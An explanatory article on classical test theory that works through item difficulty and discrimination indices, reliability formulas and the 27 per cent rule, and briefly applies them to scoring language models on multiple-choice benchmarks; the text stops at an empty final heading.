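# Item difficulty and discrimination indices, and their use for scoring machines on multiple-choice tests

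## What are item statistics, and where do they come from?

Item statistics are numbers that describe how a group of examinees answered one test question, called an item. The two simplest are the difficulty index, which is the share of examinees who answer the item correctly, and the discrimination index, which is the difference in that share between examinees with high and low scores on the whole test. Test makers use both to decide which items to keep, rewrite or drop. The indices belong to classical test theory, an account of error in test scores that psychologists and statisticians developed between 1904 and the late 1960s.

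Frederick Kelly, an educator in Kansas who worried that teachers' marks were unreliable, published some of the first multiple-choice items in 1915. Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, reproduce one of them. The child has to decide whether apples or oranges have the thinner peeling and draw a line around the name of that fruit.

A test maker would want to know whether this item is too easy or too hard for the children who will take the test, or misleading. The item looks easy, but a child who has eaten only tangerines and has watched someone peel an apple with a blunt knife could choose oranges for a sensible reason. The person who wrote the item is the least likely to notice this. The test maker can find out by giving the item to a group of children and seeing who gets it right.

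### The response matrix

In this invented example, six pupils take a five-item test, and Kelly's item is the last. A scorer writes 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Pupil | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
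| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A table like this, with a row for each examinee and a column for each item, is called a response matrix. Adding along a row gives an examinee's total score, while item statistics come from the columns. Three of the six pupils got item 5 right, which is the average result expected from random guessing between two options. It is more worrying that pupils A and B, who made no other mistakes, missed this item, while pupil F got it right and every other item wrong.

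Such a column could have several causes. According to the University of Washington's *Item Analysis*, a guide to the reports of its test-scoring program, low discrimination often results from ambiguous wording. The University of Minnesota's *Item Analysis Report* says that an item very few people answer correctly may cover material they have not learned, or may be faulty, perhaps because the answer key has the wrong option marked as correct. Someone has to read the item to find out which, because the statistics alone are not enough to tell.

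The six pupils are the reference group, the set of examinees whose answers go into the statistics. An item statistic describes the item and this group together. If six greengrocers answered the same item, the column would look quite different. The University of Minnesota warns that difficulty values depend so heavily on the group that they do not indicate how hard the item would be for a group of different ability.

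### True scores and reliability

Schools mostly care about the last column of the table, the total scores. Classical test theory starts from the thought that luck has a hand in those totals: a pupil guesses well, misreads a line, or happens to have revised the right chapter. The theory splits the score in two:

X = T + E

Here X is the observed score, T the true score and E the error. T is an expected value, the hypothetical average of the scores a person would get over infinitely many independent sittings, without tiring or remembering earlier ones. The name "true score" is slightly misleading, because T is not a perfect measure of what the person knows. Hambleton and Jones explain in a teaching module on test theory that a person's true score depends on the tasks the test maker selects, although the person's ability does not.

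In the 1950s, Frederic Lord of the Educational Testing Service in the United States gave a rough estimate of the size of E for one person. If the items are a random sample from a very large pool, the standard deviation of the error for someone with x items right out of n is about √(x(n − x)/(n − 1)). For a candidate with 30 right out of 40, this is 2.8 points, so another candidate with 32 right has not clearly done better.

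Across a whole group, scores spread out for two reasons: people have different true scores, and they have different luck. Because T is each person's own average, the errors average out to zero at every level of true score and so do not correlate with it. The variances (the usual measure of spread) then simply add up:

Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E)

Reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from true scores, Var(T)/Var(X). If the observed variance is 25 and the error variance is 5, reliability is 20/25, or 0.8. If everyone in a group has the same true score, Var(T) is zero and so is the reliability, no matter how carefully the test was built.

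Since nobody observes T, testers have to estimate the ratio indirectly. Take two forms of a test on which everyone has the same true score and the errors are equally large. If the errors on one form are independent of the errors on the other, the correlation between the two sets of scores equals the reliability. Independence is the assumption that can fail. Traub (1997), in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, gives the example of a person who is ill when taking both tests. In 1937 Frederic Kuder and Marion Richardson published a way to manage with a single sitting:

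reliability ≈ n/(n − 1) × (1 − Σpq/Var(X))

where n is the number of items, p is the share of examinees who got a given item right, q is 1 − p, and the sum runs over all the items. For the six pupils above, the formula gives 0.33. Take out item 5, add up the totals again, and it gives 0.83. Six pupils are far too few for a serious estimate, but the arithmetic shows why a tester would look at items one at a time. One bad column was drowning out differences on which the other four columns agreed.

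The statistician Truman Kelley objected in 1942 that the Kuder–Richardson formula suits only tests whose items all share one underlying factor. He showed that a test whose items had nothing in common could still correlate reasonably well with a similar test, even though the formula would give a value of zero. An item that doesn't correlate with the others may be measuring something else worth knowing.

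### Validity

A very reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. The essay *Thorndike and Wood* recounts that the tester B. D. Wood called the true-false test a good example of an objective scale, since any two competent people with the key would mark a paper alike. Wood also conceded that such a scale might not measure what it is supposed to measure. In that case the scores lack validity, which is support from evidence and argument for a particular interpretation of them.

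Support for one interpretation of a test's scores can be strong while support for another is weak. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces sent about 1,050 men to pilot training regardless of their scores on the qualifying tests, which let researchers check how well the scores predicted later performance. Clauser and colleagues report that two thirds of the men in the top two of nine score bands finished the course, against fewer than 3 per cent of those in the bottom two. When researchers used the scores to predict later accidents from pilot error, that advantage fell from more than twenty to one to less than two to one. They could not show that higher scorers did better in combat. The scores were good predictors of who would finish flying school, but they gave a selection board little basis for predicting performance in war.

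### How testers came to study single items

Traub dates classical test theory from a correction devised by Charles Spearman, a psychologist who wanted to study intelligence. In 1904 Spearman pointed out that random error in two tests makes the correlation between them come out too low. His correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. The statistician Karl Pearson had found a correlation of about 0.5 between brothers on mental traits, the same as on physical ones, and Spearman corrected the mental figure to 0.8. Pearson objected, correctly, that the formula could yield correlations above 1. Spearman attributed such cases to sampling error and advised treating them as 1. The theory's definition of reliability grew out of the quantities Spearman needed for his correction.

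Spearman's formulas dealt with whole tests. Alfred Binet and Theodore Simon, working in Paris from 1905 on a way to identify children who needed special schooling, studied the separate tasks. They tried many tasks and kept those that separated older children from younger ones, often testing only 8 to 15 children at each age. In the United States, Edward Thorndike calculated the proportion of pupils in each school grade who answered each question correctly, and used these proportions to build a common scale for the grades. In 1925 Louis Thurstone converted pass rates into positions on a line, where an item that half the group passes sits at the middle of the group's range of ability and an item that fewer people pass sits higher.

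The volume of testing made this sort of work routine. The US Army examined 1,726,966 men in the First World War, by its own count, and the main test was largely multiple-choice. Clauser and colleagues report that by 1922 publishers were selling more than 40 group intelligence tests, and that over 3 million American pupils took one in the following school year. The appetite for ranking people also had an ugly side. Spearman and Pearson were committed eugenicists, and Kelley advised a eugenics committee. A clerk with a key could mark multiple-choice papers, and *A Brief Recounting of the First Four Millennia of Testing* (2025) credits the format with objective scoring, which college entrance essays had never had. Once markers no longer disagreed, much of the remaining error came from the choice of items.

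A selection board that had to rank thousands of candidates had a practical reason to care about that choice. An item that everybody passes takes up time without changing anyone's rank, and an item like number 5 in the table changes the ranks of the wrong people. In 1936, a year before the paper with Kuder, Richardson showed mathematically that discarding the items that correlate poorly with the total score raises a test's reliability, assuming that the test's length is fixed and all items have about the same variance.

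With slide rules and mechanical calculators, calculating just one of those correlations could take hours, even days, and a long test needed one for every item. Testers therefore looked for shortcuts and compared them. In one trial from the 1930s, Lentz used four methods to pick the best 100 items from a 150-item test of conservatism, and judged each method by the reliability of the resulting test. Kelley's 1939 paper on selecting upper and lower groups for checking items dealt with the shortcut that lasted, which was to compare the highest scorers with the lowest and leave out the middle.

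A. P. Johnson of Purdue University then sought a single number to summarize the comparison. According to the abstract of *An Index of Item Validity Providing a Correction for Chance Success* (Johnson, 1947), the aim was an index that would be comparable between easy and hard items and between items with different numbers of options. In 1951, Johnson proposed the upper-lower, or U-L, index, a simple difference between the high-scoring and low-scoring groups. Warren Findley showed mathematically that this difference reflects precisely how effective items are, relative to one another, at discriminating. His proof appeared in *A Rationale for Evaluation of Item Discrimination Statistics* (Findley, 1954), a memorandum for the Educational Testing Service that became a journal article in 1956. Findley also showed that when more low scorers than high scorers choose a wrong option, the size of the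 gap measures how much that option contributes to the item's success. He intended the work for the subject teachers who write most tests, as well as for specialists.

Sorting test-takers into upper and lower groups by total score is convenient, but each item is then judged against the test it belongs to. Binet and Simon instead judged their tasks against age, which is independent of the test. With total scores, an item can look good only if people who do well on it also tend to do well on the other items. If most of the items measure the wrong thing, these statistics will favour items that measure the same wrong thing.

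Harold Gulliksen's *Theory of Mental Tests* (1950) and Lord and Melvin Novick's *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (1968) gave the theory its settled form. The second book included four chapters by Allan Birnbaum on item response theory, a rival approach that models the probability of a correct answer from the examinee's ability and the item's properties. Thurstone, who had done much to build the field, had written in 1932 that its correlational methods had probably "stifled scientific imagination as often as they have been of service".

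### A machine sits the test

All these people had human examinees in mind, but the algebra does not depend on the examinees being human. Traub notes in a footnote that classical test theory applies to measurements of the members of any collection of objects.

Researchers now give tests to language models, which are computer programs that generate text. The test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of items with an answer key, used to compare models. For a multiple-choice benchmark, a script gives the model each question and its lettered options, extracts the letter from the model's reply, and checks it against the key. The result is a row of 1s and 0s like pupil A's, but it may have thousands of columns.

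Researchers usually report only one number from that row, the percentage correct. This percentage weights every item equally, whether nearly all other models get the item right or almost none do, and even if the item's answer key is wrong. The row cannot be recovered from the percentage, and without the rows for this model and others, nobody can read down a column to see how the models did on a given item.

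## What does the difficulty index measure?

The easiest thing to do with a column of a response matrix is to count the 1s. Dividing that count by the number of examinees gives the difficulty index:

p = R/n

Here R is the number of examinees who answered the item correctly and n is the size of the reference group. *Item Statistics and Analysis*, a textbook chapter from Brigham Young University, gives an example in which 49 of 62 students answered an item correctly, so p is 49/62, or 0.79. For the six pupils given Kelly's question about apples and oranges, p is 0.83 for item 1 and 0.33 for item 4.

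Item 4 is the harder of the two but has the lower "difficulty", because p rises as items get easier. El-Hamamsy, Zapata-Cáceres and colleagues (2023), in *The competent Computational Thinking test (cCTt)*, warn readers about this. Leite, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues (2025), in *From Model to Classroom*, tested reading questions on Portuguese schoolchildren and reported 1 − p instead, so their higher values indicate harder items. *Development and validation of a tool to assess researchers' knowledge* (2023) mistakenly states that higher values indicate greater difficulty, but then classes items with values of 30 per cent or less as difficult.

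Authors also disagree about which examinees to count. *Development and Validation of an Indian Nutrition and Food Literacy Tool (INFOLIT)* (2025) ranks 368 participants by total score and calculates p from only the top 92 and bottom 92. This version of p takes little extra work for anyone who has already counted the right answers in those two groups for the discrimination index, but it can differ from p calculated over all examinees. If 26 of the top 27 examinees pass an item, along with 40 of the middle 46 and 10 of the bottom 27, p is 0.76 over all 100 examinees but 0.67 over the top and bottom groups.

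Blank answers raise a similar problem. If 100 people take a timed test, 60 reach the last item and 45 get it right, p is 0.45 or 0.75, depending on whether n includes the people who ran out of time.

### Why items near the middle separate people best

With scores of 1 and 0, the mean score on an item is p. The squares of 1 and 0 are also 1 and 0, so the mean of the squared scores is p as well. Variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean:

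Var = p − p² = p(1 − p)

An item's variance, the pq in the Kuder–Richardson formula, is greatest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. It falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9 and is zero when everyone passes or everyone fails.

An item separates the most pairs of examinees when half of them pass it. If 50 out of 100 pass, there are 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs in which one person passes and the other fails. If 70 pass, there are 2,100 such pairs, and if 90 pass, there are 900. *Item Analysis for Educational Achievement Tests (Exams)*, a chapter of online course material, uses these products to show how much information an item gives. A ceiling item, which everyone passes, separates no pairs, and neither does an item that everyone fails, so the discrimination index has to be zero for both.

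An item can have a large variance and still be bad. A question about the result of a coin toss would have a p of about 0.5 and close to the largest possible variance, but it would rank people by luck. A ceiling item can be useful when the purpose of a test is to find out whether people know the material rather than to rank them. BYU accepts values from 0.80 to 1.00 for essential knowledge on such a mastery test. For example, it makes sense to keep a question about red lights on a driving test even if every candidate gets it right.

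### Correcting for guesses

On a multiple-choice test, some of the 1s are lucky. Suppose that a share c of the group knows the answer and everyone else picks at random among the k options. One in k of the guessers will then be right too, so that

p = c + (1 − c)/k

Sorum (1958), in *Optimum Item Difficulty for a Multiple Choice Test*, started from this equation. Solving it for c gives the corrected value:

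c = (p − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k)

For an item with four options and a p of 0.40, the proportion of examinees who know the answer is (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.20. Out of 100 examinees, 20 know the answer and 20 of the other 80 guess it correctly, which gives 40 correct answers.

Testers have long applied the same arithmetic to the rows of the matrix, subtracting 1/(k − 1) of a point for each wrong answer. *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* (Frary, 1988) gives the example of a student who answers 25 five-option items right and 12 wrong, and so scores 22. Frary considers the assumption behind the formula simplistic, since people who don't know an answer often have partial knowledge.

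Suppose that all 80 guessers in the example can rule out one wrong option. About 27 of them will answer correctly, so p rises to 0.47 and the corrected value to 0.29, although still only 20 people know the answer. False beliefs can lower the corrected value. If all 80 choose the same wrong option, p is 0.20 and the corrected value is −0.07, which is impossible for a share of people. Cureton (1967), in *Difficulty Scaling of Recognition Items*, noted that the usual method cannot place such items on a scale. He proposed raising p to a power, chosen so that the point halfway between chance and 1 becomes 0.5. With four options, the power is about 1.47 and a p of 0.20 becomes 0.09.

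The assumption is only approximately true in practice. According to Frary, when examinees in several studies went back to items they had left blank, they answered correctly more often than chance would predict. In *The Effect of Difficulty and Chance Success on Item-Test Correlation*, Plumlee (1950) gave the same mathematics items with and without options, and used equations to predict the multiple-choice results from the results without options. Most of the predictions did not differ significantly from the actual results, but the equations tended to overstate how much guessing lowers reliability. Plumlee expected this, because item writers choose popular wrong answers as options, and these attract people who would otherwise have guessed. The correction is therefore a fair first approximation for a whole test like Plumlee's, but a poor guide to any item with a tempting wrong option.

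Guessing also raises the ideal value of p. If half the group knows the answer to a four-option item and the rest guess, p is 0.625, not 0.5. Lord (1952) compared hypothetical tests in *The Relation of the Reliability of Multiple-Choice Tests to the Distribution* and found that reliability is highest when items are somewhat easier than this halfway point between chance and a perfect score. The University of Washington, citing Lord, lists ideal values of 0.70 for five options, 0.74 for four, 0.77 for three and 0.85 for true-false items.

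Going past halfway between chance and a perfect score reduces the noise from guessing. If people either know the answer or guess at random, luck accounts for 40 per cent of the variance of a four-option item at p = 0.625, but 34 per cent at 0.74, because fewer people are guessing. The University of Texas at Austin's *Interpreting Test Results* recommends values "slightly higher than midway", but the values it lists, 0.60, 0.62, 0.66 and 0.75, are the midpoints truncated to two decimal places.

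All these targets are for tests that rank a whole group. Sorum's procedure was for a board that wants to select a particular proportion of the candidates, in which case the best difficulty depends on that proportion.

### How precise is p?

The examinees are usually a sample from some larger population, and another sample would have given a slightly different p. If they answer independently, the standard error, which is the typical size of this sampling error, is

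SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a p of 0.70, the standard error is 0.084 with 30 examinees and 0.014 with 1,000. A range of two standard errors either way runs from 0.53 to 0.87 for the small group and from 0.67 to 0.73 for the large one. BYU mentions 100 to 200 respondents as a common recommendation, which gives a standard error of 0.05 to 0.03. Leite and colleagues had an average of 45 answers per item. Their items were mostly easy, with p a little under 0.8, so the standard error was about 0.06, and two items whose values differ by 0.1 could well be equally hard for Portuguese children in general.

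The formula fails at the ends of the scale. If all 30 examinees pass an item, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies that the item's difficulty is known exactly. But if 90 per cent of the population can answer an item, a group of 30 will still all pass it about 4 times in 100. In a larger group, someone would fail some of these ceiling items.

### What counts as easy?

Test makers often sort items into easy, moderate and hard. The cut-offs below come from two university guides and three studies. One study is by El-Hamamsy and colleagues. The other two are *Assessing Student Ability to Select an Algorithmic Paradigm* (Pradhan Newar, Shindler and Poulsen, 2026), which tested computer science students, and *Comparative analysis of short answer questions and multiple-choice questions in formative assessment* (2026), which studied first-year medical students.

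| Source | Hard, or too hard | Easy, or too easy |
|---|---|---|
| University of Washington | 0.50 or below | 0.85 or above |
| BYU | below 0.30 | 0.80 or above |
| El-Hamamsy and colleagues | below 0.25 | above 0.85 |
| Pradhan Newar and colleagues | below 0.20 | above 0.80 |
| *Comparative analysis of short answer questions and multiple-choice questions in formative assessment* | 0.30 or below | above 0.70 |

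The medical students' examiners classify an item with a p of 0.75 as easy, while everyone else in the table places it in the middle. Only the University of Washington classifies an item with a p of 0.45 as hard. These cut-offs are conventions. The University of Washington calls its own classification arbitrary, and BYU and El-Hamamsy and colleagues say much the same of such cut-offs.

The bands are also the same regardless of how many options an item has. Blind guessing would produce a p of 0.50 on a true-false item. On a five-option item with the same p, the correction for guessing gives 0.375, so presumably more than a third of the group knew the answer.

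### The same item in two classes

In an invented example, two classes of 30 pupils answer the same item on percentages. Pupils who understand percentages each have a 90 per cent chance of getting it right, and those who don't each have a 30 per cent chance. In the first class, 25 pupils understand and 5 don't, so the expected number of right answers is 22.5 + 1.5 = 24, and p is 0.80. In the second class, 5 understand and 25 don't, so the expected number is 4.5 + 7.5 = 12, and p is 0.40. The value of p halves only because fewer pupils in the second class understand percentages.

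El-Hamamsy and colleagues saw this happen when they compared Swiss pupils in four school grades on a 25-item test of computational thinking, which covers programming ideas such as loops and conditions. By their cut-offs, two items were too easy and three too hard for grade 3. In grade 5, seven were too easy and none too hard. However, the items largely kept their order of difficulty, so p was more useful for ranking the items than for measuring how hard any one of them is.

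Harold Gulliksen pointed out in 1950 that p rises and falls with the ability of the group, and that hardly anyone had studied the effect. Wright and Stone (1979), in *Best Test Design*, thought that testers had done far too little about it since. "Change the children and you have a new yardstick," they wrote, and they wanted item difficulties that would stay the same whoever took the test. If language models take the test instead of people, even the items' order of difficulty may change.

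### Why an item is hard

Suppose that 100 people answer each of four items, and that the answer key gives A as correct every time. These invented counts all produce a p of 0.25:

| What is going on | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has learned the material, and all guess | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| The wording is vague enough to make B and D defensible | 25 | 34 | 8 | 33 |
| B is wrong but matches a common misconception | 25 | 60 | 9 | 6 |
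| B is right, and the key is wrong | 25 | 60 | 9 | 6 |

The counts for the wrong options help a little, since an even spread suggests guessing. But the last two rows are identical, even though a teacher should teach the topic again in one case and correct the key in the other. The discrimination index can help tell these cases apart, because it reflects whether the people who chose B did well on the rest of the test.

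Pradhan Newar and colleagues reported difficulty values with less obvious causes. Each of their items describes a programming problem and asks which general technique would solve it. They expected students to struggle with problems that call for dynamic programming, which has a reputation for being hard. But three of these items had values of about 0.9, apparently because students recognized standard problems from class despite the new wording.

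The scoring rule also affected p. One problem had two acceptable techniques, and p was 0.89 when the researchers gave credit for naming either. In the next version students had to select both, and p was 0.41. The second group was larger and came from another university, but p shifted by about 0.1 or less for most of the reused items with a single right technique. The change of rule therefore probably caused most of the drop.

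An item's difficulty is hard to judge just from reading it. Leite and colleagues asked experts to rate how hard each question would be for an eight-year-old, and the ratings correlated only weakly with the children's results. BYU suggests asking students what they were thinking when they read the question and chose their answer.

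## How is the discrimination index calculated and read?

The difficulty index treats all the 1s in a column alike. The discrimination index also takes account of who earned them. A tester ranks the examinees by total score, takes equal-sized groups from the top and the bottom of the ranking, and compares their success on the item:

D = (U − L)/m

U and L are the numbers of right answers in the upper and lower groups, and m is the number of people in each group. D is 1 if everyone in the upper group and nobody in the lower group gets the item right, and −1 in the reverse case.

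Each group usually contains 27 per cent of the examinees. If 100 students take a biology test, that makes 27 students in each group and leaves out the middle 46. Three invented items from such a test show what can happen:

| Item | Right in top 27 | Right in bottom 27 | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a plant takes in during photosynthesis | 24 | 12 | 0.44 |
| Which organ pumps blood | 26 | 25 | 0.04 |
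| Which illness antibiotics can cure | 8 | 14 | −0.22 |

The photosynthesis item agrees well with the rest of the test. Most of the strong students answered it correctly, but fewer than half of the weak students did, and some of those 12 weak students probably guessed.

Almost everyone knows that the heart pumps blood. With only three wrong answers in the two groups, D could hardly be large, and the figures show no sign of a fault in the item.

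The antibiotics item needs attention, because the weak students did better on it than the strong ones. The next step is to count how many students in each group chose each option:

| Option | Top 27 | Bottom 27 | Difference in proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza (the answer in the key) | 8 | 14 | −0.22 |
| Strep throat | 17 | 5 | 0.44 |
| Measles | 1 | 4 | −0.11 |
| Chickenpox | 1 | 4 | −0.11 |

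The key is wrong, because antibiotics act on bacteria and strep throat is the only bacterial illness on the list. Of these 54 students, 22 chose influenza and 22 chose strep throat, so counting the answers would not have revealed the mistake. The differences add up to zero because every student chose exactly one option, so when the keyed answer has a negative value, some other option must have a positive one and is the one to check first.

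A negative D does not always mean a wrong key. Strong students sometimes see an ambiguity that weaker ones miss, and sometimes the result is just chance. Metsämuuronen (2025), in *Dimension-corrected discrimination index*, notes that D still has no sampling distribution of its own from which to judge this. The usual formula for the difference between two independent proportions gives a rough idea:

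SE ≈ √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/m)

where p₁ and p₂ are the proportions correct in the two groups. The standard error is 0.11 for the photosynthesis item and 0.13 for the antibiotics item. Two standard errors above −0.22 is 0.04, so without the option counts a tester could not be sure that the item really favoured weak students.

Small classes make this worse. With 30 pupils and groups of 8, one pupil's answer changes D by 0.125. Gordon (1976), in *A Comparison of Three Bases for Determining Item Discrimination*, cites textbook advice to split a class of fewer than 40 into halves instead. Gordon also cites Paul Diederich, who recommended halves so that every pupil could help analyse the test as a class activity.

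### What counts as a good value?

The usual cut-offs go back to Robert Ebel. According to Linacre (2002), in *Item Discrimination Indices*, Ebel's 1954 paper on classroom tests treated values of 0.4 and above as high and values below 0.2 as low. The University of Texas at Austin divides the scale further, rating items at 0.40 or higher as very good, those from 0.30 to 0.39 as good, and those from 0.20 to 0.29 lower. But it applies these bands to a correlation, which is on a different scale from D.

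Researchers often use 0.2 as the minimum D. Traxler, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory*, classify items below 0.2 as problematic, and a test maker would normally consider dropping such items. By this rule, both the heart item and the antibiotics item are problematic, though only one of them contains a mistake.

### Why 27 per cent?

Larger groups give steadier proportions, but smaller, more extreme groups differ more in what they know and contain fewer people placed there by luck. The 27 per cent rule is the best compromise under certain assumptions.

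Suppose total scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The top and bottom groups each contain a share q of the examinees, and the top group starts at a cut-off z. The mean score in the top group is φ(z)/q, where φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. The bottom group's mean is equally far below zero.

Suppose also that success on the item depends only weakly on the total score. The chance of a right answer then rises with the score in roughly a straight line, so the expected value of D is proportional to the distance between the group means, and therefore to φ(z)/q. Its standard error is proportional to 1/√q, because a group of N examinees has Nq people in each tail and the proportion correct is close to p in both. Dividing the expected difference by its error gives the quantity to maximize:

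(φ(z)/q) ÷ (1/√q) = φ(z)/√q

Setting the derivative to zero gives z = φ(z)/(2q), so the cut-off should lie halfway between the overall mean and the mean of the top group. This happens when q is 0.27, with the cut-off at 0.61 and the group's mean at 1.22.

| Share in each group | φ(z)/√q | Examinees needed to match 100 at 27 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.555 | 131 |
| 20 per cent | 0.626 | 103 |
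| 27 per cent | 0.636 | 100 |
| 33 per cent | 0.630 | 102 |
| 50 per cent | 0.564 | 127 |

The maximum is very flat, so a tester who finds quarters or thirds easier to use loses almost nothing. Splitting everyone into halves is noticeably worse, even though it uses all the papers, because the people near the middle add more noise than information.

Truman Kelley argued for 27 per cent in 1939, on the grounds that it makes the groups as large and as different as possible. Metsämuuronen points out that Kelley limited the claim to normally distributed scores with an average difficulty of 50 per cent. Cureton (1957), in *The upper and lower twenty-seven per cent rule*, gave a simpler derivation and criticized two of its assumptions.

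One of these assumptions was that scores are normally distributed. Cureton showed that if scores are instead spread evenly over a range, the best share of test takers to put in each group is a third. If q is that share, the distance between the group means is proportional to 1 − q, so the quantity to maximize is (1 − q)√q, which peaks at q = 1/3.

Cureton also questioned whether errors of measurement are equally large in the high and low groups. Lord's rough formula for the error in one person's score gives a standard error of 3.2 points for someone with 20 right out of 40, but 1.9 points for someone with 36 right. On an easy test, therefore, luck affects the top group's scores less than the bottom group's.

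Feldt (1963), in *Note on use of extreme criterion groups in item discrimination analysis*, found that groups of 27 per cent are best only when the correlation between item and criterion is close to zero. At a correlation of 0.4, groups of 20 per cent give the most precise estimate. Feldt still recommended keeping 27 per cent because it remained highly efficient. Fowler, in *Using the Extreme Groups Strategy When Measures Are Not Normally Distributed*, simulated nine kinds of score distribution, including skewed ones and ones with many outliers. The best share was about the same for all except the flat distribution, and Fowler concluded that the 27 per cent rule would suit most measurements.

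Metsämuuronen has recently argued for 20 per cent on different grounds. Across 7,948 estimates for right-or-wrong items from a Finnish mathematics test, the mean D was 0.53 with groups of 27 per cent and 0.60 with groups of 20 per cent. The larger figure is closer to the average of several measures of association that Metsämuuronen considers more accurate. This is a reason to prefer 20 per cent if D is supposed to estimate how strongly item and score are associated. But more extreme groups normally produce a larger D, and that does not make it easier to tell a good item from a bad one. For choosing items, the flat maximum in the table is more relevant, and it gives little reason to prefer either share.

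### How difficulty limits D

If 95 out of 100 students pass an item, only 5 fail. D is highest when all 5 are in the bottom group of 27, where the other 22 students pass. D is then 1 − 22/27, or 0.19, although no item with the same p could separate strong from weak students better.

Tristán López (1998), in *The Item Discrimination Index*, gives the maximum D for groups of 27 per cent. D can reach 1 when p is between 0.27 and 0.73. Above that range its maximum is (1 − p)/0.27, and below it the maximum is p/0.27. An item with a p of 0.90 can therefore have a D of at most 0.37. A tester who requires a D of at least 0.2 will reject every item with a p above about 0.946, regardless of who failed it.

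When D compares the top and bottom halves instead of the top and bottom 27 per cent, it can reach 1 only if p is exactly 0.5. Gordon counts this bias toward items of middling difficulty among the reasons for D's popularity. A tester who selects items by D will automatically drop the very easy and very hard ones, which is convenient for ranking people.

Some score reports show the maximum possible index next to the actual one. Cal State East Bay's *Discriminative Item Analysis* calculates this maximum by adding the percentages correct in the two groups and, if the sum is over 100, subtracting it from 200. For the heart item, the maximum is 0.11 and the actual D is 0.04. The University of Delaware recommends making this comparison for every item. The comparison keeps a tester from faulting an item for being easy, but it can't make up for a lack of data. Only three students missed the heart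 item, two in the bottom group and one in the top.

In *The Relativity Concept Inventory* (Aslanides and Savage, 2013), 63 physics students took a 24-item test of special relativity after a three-week course, and five questions had a D of zero or less. Those questions had a mean p of 0.85, and the top and bottom groups had only about 16 students each, so one or two unexpected answers could easily have decided the sign of D.

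D also depends on how much the examinees differ. In the previous section's example, pupils who understand percentages have a 90 per cent chance of getting the item right, and the others have a 30 per cent chance. If the total score ranks everyone who understands above everyone who doesn't, and the upper and lower groups have 8 pupils each, the expected D is 0.38 in a class of 30 where 25 understand. It is also 0.38 where 5 understand, even though p is half as large. It rises to 0.60 in an evenly divided class and is zero in a class where everyone understands. The item is the same in every class, and Tristán López accordingly writes that values of D are "descriptive of the samples, not the items".

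### Correlating the item with the total score

D ignores the middle of the ranking and treats everyone within a group alike. The ordinary correlation between an item and the total score uses every examinee's exact score. When the item has only the values 1 and 0, it simplifies to

r = (M₁ − M₀)/s × √(p(1 − p))

where M₁ is the mean total score of the examinees who passed the item, M₀ is the mean for those who failed it, and s is the standard deviation of all the total scores. Its name is the point-biserial correlation.

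When the relationship is weak and scores are normal, this correlation gives as much information from 81 examinees as D does from 100. However, Ross and Weitzman (1964), in *The Twenty-seven Per Cent Rule*, calculated that if the cost depends on the number of observations in the extreme groups, the extreme-group method can reach any given precision at a lower cost than the correlation. This mattered when clerks counted answers by hand, but with a computer there is little reason to leave out the middle of the group.

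In a normal distribution, the means of the top and bottom 27 per cent are 2.45 standard deviations apart. If the chance of success rises in a straight line with the score, it follows that

D ≈ 2.45 × r × √(p(1 − p))

A correlation of 0.40 therefore corresponds to a D of about 0.49 when p is 0.5, but only 0.29 when p is 0.9. As a result, Ebel's cut-offs for D select different items when applied to a correlation, and more easy items pass.

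In practice, the different indices usually rate the same items as best. Gordon describes a 1976 study in which Albert Oosterhof compared D with 18 other indices, using 1,000 tenth-grade pupils' answers to 50 verbal analogies. All the indices gave basically the same results. In Lentz's trial from the 1930s, which compared four methods, choosing items by D produced the most reliable test and took between a third and two thirds as long as the next quickest method. However, nobody checked whether the differences in reliability were larger than chance would produce.

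The point-biserial correlation can be well below 1 even when an item perfectly separates low scorers from high scorers. Metsämuuronen gives the example of 15 people, of whom the three with the lowest scores fail an item and everyone else passes. The correlation is only 0.66, and D with groups of four is 0.75. An older alternative, the biserial correlation, is meant to remove this limit by treating right and wrong answers as two halves of a hidden normal distribution. Linacre, who prefers the point-biserial, plots data from 1950 in which the biserial correlation sometimes exceeds 1.

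### Taking the item out of the total

There is a flaw in correlating an item with the total score, which is that the item is part of the total. Suppose that a test consists of n items that have nothing to do with each other and are all equally difficult. Each should have a discrimination of zero. But the total has n times the variance of one item, and an item's covariance with the total is simply its own variance, so the correlation is

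r = 1/√n

The general formula in Richardson's *Notes on the Rationale of Item Analysis* gives the same result for unrelated items. The correlation is 0.10 on a test of 100 items, 0.20 on a test of 25 items and 0.45 on a test of 5 items.

The remedy is to subtract the item from the total before calculating the correlation. The result is the item-rest correlation. Henrysson (1963) devoted a paper to this correction, and the University of Washington's scoring program uses the score on all other items for its discrimination index. A tester who already has r, the standard deviation s of the total scores and the item's standard deviation sᵢ can convert one into the other:

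item-rest correlation = (r·s − sᵢ)/√(s² + sᵢ² − 2·r·s·sᵢ)

For Kelly's question about apples and oranges, the correlation with the six pupils' total scores is −0.41. It drops to −0.67 when the totals exclude that question. Including the question raises the correlation because its scores are then partly correlated with themselves, which masks some of its disagreement with the other four items.

D is inflated in the same way, though testers seldom correct for it. On a test of 40 unrelated items with a p of 0.6, the correlation of 1/√40 corresponds to a D of about 0.19, so an item could nearly reach the usual minimum of 0.2 without agreeing with any other item. On shorter tests, reaching the minimum is even weaker evidence that an item agrees with the others, unless the tester ranks people by their scores on the remaining items.

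### How discriminating items make a test reliable

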